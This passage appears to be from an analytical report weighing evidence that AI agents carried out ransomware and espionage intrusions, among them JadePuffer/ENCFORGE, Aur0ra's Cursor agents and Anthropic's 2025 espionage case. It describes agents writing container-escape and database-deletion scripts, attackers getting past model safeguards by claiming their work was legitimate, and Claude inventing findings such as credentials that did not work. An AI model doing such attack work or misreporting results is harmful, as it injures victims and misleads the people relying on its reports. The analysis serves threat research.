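Many of the payloads contained comments explaining the code's purpose. One comment introduced a list of "High-ROI databases to drop", meaning those expected to give the best return on investment. Another message gave a database's size as the reason for deleting it as well.

Clark argues that people don't annotate code they will use once and throw away, while models annotate it by default. Baciu applies the same reasoning to the labelled output at the schools, but the evidence is better here. A person could have typed a label such as "done", because it takes a second and can be useful, but someone who has already decided to delete a database has no use for an explanation of the business case for deleting it.

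The comments are good evidence of who wrote the code, but they don't reliably show what happened. The comment about high-value databases also included the claim that the attacker had already copied the data to another server, and Sysdig found nothing to confirm that. The comments also don't prove that the model chose the criterion itself, because the operator may have told it to go after whatever was most valuable.

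Clark's other main argument is based on text in ordinary language that was planted on the target. The attacker responded in a way that Clark thinks made sense only if it had understood the text, and it did so again in sessions weeks apart. Outsiders can't judge how convincing this evidence is, because Clark doesn't publish the text or describe the response, perhaps so that the trick will work again.

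The attacker's speed and its understanding of the text together point to a model in an agentic loop, which can both write code quickly and understand text. A person could have understood the text but would have struggled to write the code so quickly, and a conventional script would not have understood it.

### Why paying would not have recovered the data

Ransomware works as extortion only if the attacker can reverse the damage, so the program normally keeps the encryption key in a form that only the attacker can use. JadePuffer's code generated a random key and printed it once, but did not save it or send it anywhere, so the attacker would have had no stored key to give a victim who paid. The code then deleted the original configuration data and the table that held earlier versions.

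Clark's conclusion that the configurations are unrecoverable may be slightly too strong. Later payloads responded to the printed output of earlier ones, so the attacker evidently received that output, and its logs may still contain a copy of the key. The code also passed the key to MySQL as part of a command, and a database server set to log every command would have recorded it. Recovering the key would not restore the databases that the attacker deleted outright.

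Developer documentation uses the Bitcoin address in the ransom note as an example, so the address appears many times in the text that models learn from. It is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions. The model may have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case a ransom payment might have gone to a stranger, or the operator may control the wallet. Clark lists the address among four lines of evidence for AI but concedes that Sysdig can't tell which explanation is right, so it adds little to the other three.

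### ENCFORGE

The attacker soon came back to the same Langflow server with better software. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), published on 20 July, describes a purpose-built encryption program called ENCFORGE. Its ransom note gave the same email address as the June note.

ENCFORGE fixes the main fault in the earlier extortion: the attacker could now, in principle, restore the files of a victim who paid. The program encrypts files with one key, then encrypts that key with a public key built into the program. Only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it. The program can't send data out, and Sysdig saw no theft in this session, so the attacker could not also threaten to publish stolen files.

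The ransomware looks for about 180 types of file, including trained AI models, the data used to train them and the indexes that AI applications search. It encrypts the models much as other ransomware encrypts documents, although Sysdig wrote in its headline that it was built to "destroy AI models". Clark writes that victims often can't restore a production model from backup, and advises keeping offline copies, which would let them do so. Sysdig's estimate of $75,000 to $500,000 to rebuild a model applies to a victim without a recent copy.

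During this session the attacker was inside a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, and tried but failed to download ENCFORGE. The attacker responded by writing scripts to break out of the container and run ENCFORGE on the machine itself. Clark counts six scripts in 5 minutes and 24 seconds in the text, but the timeline lists seven versions over 5 minutes and 27 seconds. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument that each version corrected a fault in the one before.

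It is less clear whether ENCFORGE ever ran. The final script was supposed to copy the program from its download folder, run it and count the encrypted files. But the earlier check had found no program in that folder, so the script had nothing to copy unless a later download succeeded. Clark also gives no count of encrypted files. The session is therefore good evidence that the attacker could adapt quickly, but not that ENCFORGE damaged anyone's models.

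### The dispute over "fully autonomous"

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, presents JadePuffer as an attack that an AI agent planned and executed without human direction.

Clark described a larger human role in an interview for CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. A person had set up the operation, chosen the victim, and provided the servers that controlled the attack and were meant to receive stolen data. Clark still maintained that the model's own decisions, "rather than a human at the keyboard", drove the attack. The two statements are compatible because the first mainly concerns preparation and the second concerns the intrusion.

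A more serious gap in the claim of autonomy is where the attacker got the credentials for the database server. CyberScoop reports that they did not come from the victim's environment and infers that a person had obtained them in an earlier break-in. That is plausible, but Clark says only that their origin is unknown. The operator might have bought them, or the agent might have found them in a session that Sysdig didn't record. They gave the attacker full control of the main target's database, so one of the hardest parts of the attack was over before the recorded part began.

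CyberScoop also says Sysdig found evidence that the attacker used several models, and mentions access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. In Clark's account, those keys are among the things the attacker searched for on the Langflow server, so they are not evidence of which model did the searching.

Other outlets were more sceptical. IT Pro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* says the attack "still needed a human in the loop". That phrase usually means somebody approves or corrects the AI's actions as it works, but the human role Clark describes came mostly beforehand. The security company Expel put "first" in quotation marks in the title of *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026). By late August, the notes for *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an episode of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast with Clark as a guest,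 called the attack "one of the first documented cases".

Nobody outside the operation has seen the model's instructions, so it is unclear how much the model decided. The operator might have told it only to extort the owner of a certain server, or given it a plan that listed every stage. With a detailed plan, the model would still have written the code and fixed the faults, but a person would have designed the attack. Bitdefender's "AI-operated" category covers both possibilities.

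### JadePuffer and the schools compared

| | JadePuffer, June 2026 | 3AM at the schools, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goals | A person chose the victim, and the model may have chosen which databases to delete | Probably a person, judging by the pauses before new tasks |
| How much the model ran | Probably most of the recorded intrusion | Perhaps the retries and the domain trusts, possibly nothing |
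| Pace | 11 to 19 seconds between steps in the account sequence | 40 to 101 seconds before each retry |
| Explanation in the code | Comments giving reasons for actions and targets | Output with labels |
| Target | A Langflow server and a database server | Connected Windows networks, with 37 machines encrypted |
| Value as extortion | Poor, because the attacker kept no key | Better, because the attacker had also stolen financial files, though no payment is known |

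The difference in pace is weaker evidence against Bitdefender's theory than it appears from the table, because an agent can evidently be as slow as the attacker at the schools. In the ENCFORGE session, the gaps between script versions ranged from 22 seconds to 2 minutes and 24 seconds, which covers the full range of delays at the schools. But JadePuffer was writing whole scripts in those gaps, while the known retries at the schools were single commands.

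JadePuffer also left three of the four signs Baciu lists. It wrote a file to mark the end of one stage, labeled its output and produced successive versions of the same script. This supports Baciu's view that models work this way, but it doesn't show how often people do the same. The match is also less impressive because Sysdig's report came out four months before Bitdefender's, so analysts already knew to look for such signs.

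Both companies worked from evidence on the victims' side, but Sysdig's evidence rules out more explanations. The specific corrections count against prepared scripts and ordinary automation, as Trend Micro argued, and the pace makes a person with a chatbot unlikely. That makes a closed loop by far the best explanation. At the schools, all four explanations remain possible, partly because the published retries are simpler and slower. Clark also prints long excerpts from the payloads, so outsiders can check much of Sysdig's reasoning against the code.

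JadePuffer makes it somewhat more plausible that a loop was used at the schools, because it shows that at least one criminal had a working loop three months earlier. It is weaker evidence of what a loop could do in a school network. JadePuffer mainly attacked two neglected servers and began with full access to the database on the more important one, whereas the 3AM affiliate, by Coker's account, had to work across three domains and 50 machines.

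## Attacks in which the AI's instructions were recovered

In late August 2026, Sophos obtained records of what a ransomware crew had told its AI agents to do, which is evidence that Bitdefender lacks. The crew runs the Aur0ra (also spelled Aurora) ransomware and used Cursor, a coding assistant owned by SpaceX, whose agents can run commands as well as write code.

### Aur0ra

As Markovic explains in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026), the operators gave the agents stolen VPN logins, proxy access, targets and objectives. The agents then mapped each network and its Active Directory, searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little human input. They gained control of the domain in some networks, and Aur0ra later named three of those victims on its leak site. People still broke into the networks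 and deployed the ransomware.

*Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (Coker, 2026) lists "exploitation" among the agents' tasks. The term could seem to mean breaking in, but *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) specifies that this work began after an agent had received credentials or an existing route in.

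Sophos also obtained some of the operators' instructions, written in Russian. In one, the operators told an agent to stop guessing domain administrators' passwords and try quieter methods. In another, they asked for the victim's backup servers, storage and virtualization systems. The instruction about password guessing suggests that a person was following the agent's work and correcting it, while leaving the agent to write and run the commands.

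The records also show that the attacks ran through Cursor's own model, Composer, and models from Anthropic (which makes Claude), xAI and Moonshot. The operators used Anthropic's models almost exclusively at first and added the others later. Sophos thinks the change may reflect the operators moving from building tools to carrying out intrusions.

OODA Loop reports that the security company Gambit recovered an exact model identifier, "claude-4.5-sonnet-thinking", from the crew's exposed infrastructure. With that identifier, Bitdefender would have to test only one model on the faulty Veeam call.

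The published counts of Aur0ra's victims differ, mostly because they measure different things. The Hacker News counts ten targets of the Cursor agent, and OODA Loop cites Reuters for at least seven companies breached between 8 April and 21 May. CloudSEK's *Caught in 4K* (2026) describes one affiliate's activity against more than twenty organisations from April to July, four of which later appeared on the leak site. Sophos counts only the three victims whose domains the agents had gained control of.

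Three security companies have described Aur0ra's use of AI, but their accounts aren't all independent. Markovic notes that Gambit and CloudSEK apparently worked from the same exposed directory, and Sophos, which recovered its records in the same month, may have used it too. Still, more than one company has read the evidence on Aur0ra, while it isn't known whether more than one has read the schools' logs.

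### Other affiliates who used agents

Another ransomware affiliate, working with the Rhysida group, left a server open to the internet. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes what CloudSEK found there, including the operator's notes for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The operator had written handover files to paste into each new session. The files listed the agent's current target, the access it already had and the rules that applied. One rule forbade it to test stolen credentials without the operator's permission.

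These files show that evidence of an attacker pasting text into an AI system does not rule out an agent working in a loop. The Rhysida operator pasted text once per session, and the agent then carried on by itself. Baciu's caveat about the schools is that a person might instead have been carrying instructions and results back and forth throughout.

The agent did not make the Rhysida affiliate especially successful. The operator scanned hundreds of thousands of UK hostnames for one flaw without a confirmed hit. The successes came from leaked passwords and one unpatched program.

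Attackers sometimes use AI for the break-in itself. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes affiliates who used AI to exploit edge systems, the devices that connect a network to the internet. They targeted an estimated 62 organisations, with a person approving the AI's work.

*AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) uses the attacker's own staging server to reconstruct a campaign delegated almost entirely to AI. Between 10 and 15 September, three open-source harnesses worked through 105 attack projects almost unattended, and the attacker compromised at least 27 companies. The intrusion at the schools began in the same week, so this degree of automation was clearly available to criminals by then. But the retail attacker was stealing payment cards from online shops, where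 the same approach can work on many similar sites. A connected group of school networks offers fewer opportunities to reuse an approach.

### What this adds to the case about the schools

Aur0ra's division of work closely resembles the one Bitdefender infers at the schools, with a person choosing the objectives and a model doing the laborious work inside the network. The attackers in both cases were also interested in backups, though most ransomware crews are.

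Like JadePuffer, this case makes Bitdefender's inference more plausible to begin with, particularly the inference of a loop. It doesn't strengthen the delays or the labelled output as evidence, and it can't show what a different affiliate did in September.

Aur0ra also shows why an investigator might find no AI software on a victim's machines. One operator offered to set up a proxy, a relay that lets a program on the attacker's computer reach machines inside the victim's network. The agent stays on the attacker's computer, and the victim's logs record only its connections and commands. Finding no AI program at the schools would therefore be weak evidence against a loop.

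Several ransomware affiliates are known to have used agents, but this is weak evidence that the schools' attacker used one rather than pasting from a chatbot, because exposed servers are a biased sample. Coding agents such as Cursor and OpenCode leave instructions and logs on the machine where they run, so anyone who finds the machine open can read them. A chatbot in a web browser usually keeps its history in the user's account with the provider, so researchers might find no sign of AI on an exposed server used by an affiliate who worked that way. The known cases therefore give little indication of how many affiliates use chatbots instead.

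### The prompt logs that Talos collected

Talos's August 2026 study, based on prompt logs and related files from attackers' machines, covers more attackers and a wider range of crimes. Talos sorted the activity into writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations, and searching for security flaws.

In that last kind, Talos often couldn't tell criminals from researchers who had permission to test a system. A log records what a person told the model to do, but the person may have lied to the model about who they were and what they were allowed to do.

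Some of the files show which of the agent's actions needed a person's approval. One French-speaking attacker, who was collecting stolen credentials, had approved 121 command patterns in advance, including live tests of whether the credentials worked, so the agent could run these without asking. The Rhysida operator required the agent to get approval before such tests. A victim might see the same login attempt in either case, and only the attacker's files would show whether a person had approved it.

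Talos found that what attackers achieved with AI depended largely on their existing skill. One operator who knew the bulk email business but not programming had a model build and run a mailing platform. The platform's messages failed a standard authentication check throughout the recorded period, and the model spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing problems its own changes had caused. By contrast, the operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided attacks among more than a dozen specialised agents, which could take an intrusion from reconnaissance to lasting access without a human operating them. The operators compromised a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia.

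Taking many actions did not guarantee success either. In one case, a model tried about 1.9 million passwords without logging in. In another, a model took more than 4,200 actions over two sessions and found recordings from live cameras, but failed to take over the server that hosted them.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, meaning how an attacker organises the AI's work, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, while technical skill no longer does. This seems to conflict with the other finding about skill, but the two can be reconciled because organising agents is also a skill, though a different one from writing an exploit. Hephaestus was effective largely because its operators had organised the agents well.

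Talos' finding is relevant to the attack on the schools because a competent affiliate would need an AI model less than a beginner would, but would benefit more from it. Competence is therefore little reason to doubt that the 3AM affiliate used one.

The Talos study also shows that records of an attacker's AI use don't necessarily link the AI to the attack. One attacker ran a network that secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines, with as many as 582 connected at once. They used AI widely on their servers, mostly for administration and repairs, but none of the recovered conversations connected the AI to the mining tools. If investigators seized the 3AM affiliate's computer and found a chatbot on it, they would still have to match its answers to commands that ran at the schools.

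The mining operation also passed commands and their results through a configuration setting in a file-sharing program. This resembles the "registry-as-transport channel" that Bitdefender's researchers found unusual at the schools. Talos couldn't tie AI to the mining tools, so the resemblance is no reason to think a model invented this kind of channel.

### Anthropic's view from the provider's side

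An AI company can see the requests sent to its models, whatever happens to the attacker's computer. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

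Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to active attack and the use of stolen credentials, and decided which data to take. As in the Aur0ra attacks and most of those Talos studied, the attackers got past the model's safeguards largely by claiming that their work was legitimate.

Anthropic based the 80% to 90% figure on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but does not define a unit of work, so the figure is imprecise. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and using a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours on a database and a person spent five to 20 minutes. If the shorter human times match the shorter Claude times, and the longer match the longer, people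 accounted for only about 3% to 5% of the time in these examples. The overall human share of 10% to 20% may include preparation or may measure something other than hours.

Anthropic also could see only the group's use of Claude. If the attackers did part of the job by hand or with another company's model, the calculation would leave that part out, and Claude's true share would be lower.

The evidence that no person was relaying each command by hand is stronger, because requests arrived at a sustained rate of several per second, faster than anyone can copy text between windows. Anthropic used timing here much as Baciu did, but the retries at the schools were far slower, so they don't rule out copying.

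Anthropic could not learn everything that happened at the victims' end from the model's output. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work. Sela therefore separates claims in the AI's logs from stolen data found on the attacker's server and from compromises confirmed on live websites. The schools' logs are better evidence of what happened at the victims' end than a chat transcript, because they record commands that ran.

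### The criticism that nobody could check

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, objected that Anthropic's November report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical details, such as the attacker's internet addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. He also said that the techniques were off the shelf and that outsiders had little means of validating the report.

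This criticism is fair. With a list of addresses, a company that suspected it was among the 30 targets could have searched its records, and other security firms could have connected the group to attacks they already knew about. Indicators can confirm that somebody attacked a network from a certain address, but the most striking claim, about how much of the work Claude did, can be checked only against Anthropic's own records of requests and replies.

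Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, instead attacked Anthropic's motives, accusing the company of using dubious studies to scare people so that regulators would suppress open-source models, The Stack reported. A commercial motive is a reason to want outside checks, as it is with Bitdefender, but it doesn't show that the campaign was invented. Anthropic was also admitting that attackers had used its product against major companies and government agencies.

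Anthropic has since answered part of Beaumont's complaint by including indicators of compromise for several newer cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September. Anthropic also reports that the way of working it described in November 2025 has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In most of the operations in the new report, AI executed or coordinated the attacks, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common this arrangement is among attackers in general.

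### Which record answers which question

| Question | Schools: victims' logs | Aur0ra: operators' records | 2025 espionage: provider's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model was it? | Unknown, if there was one | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Composer and models from xAI and Moonshot | Claude, but any other company's model would be invisible |
| Who gave the orders? | Unknown | Russian-speaking operators | A group that Anthropic ties to the Chinese state |
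| Did a person carry each command? | Possibly | No, the agents worked with little input | No, the requests came too fast |
| Did the commands run on the victim's machines? | Yes, the logs record them | Often, but the victims' logs would be better proof | Sometimes, but Claude invented some results |

A provider can usually identify the account that made a request, but that account may not belong to the attacker. Anthropic's September report describes a political hacker who used only stolen access keys for a month, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners. Identifying the account used in the attack on the schools might therefore lead investigators to another victim.

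An attacker's own files can also name the wrong model. Anthropic found a criminal reseller whose customers thought they were buying cheap access to Claude, but the reseller sent their requests to a different model. A customer's settings could therefore name Claude even though Claude processed none of their requests. The provider's records would expose the mistake if investigators knew which provider to ask. Bitdefender could not rule out that the attacker in the schools case ran a model on their own hardware, in which case no provider would have a record.
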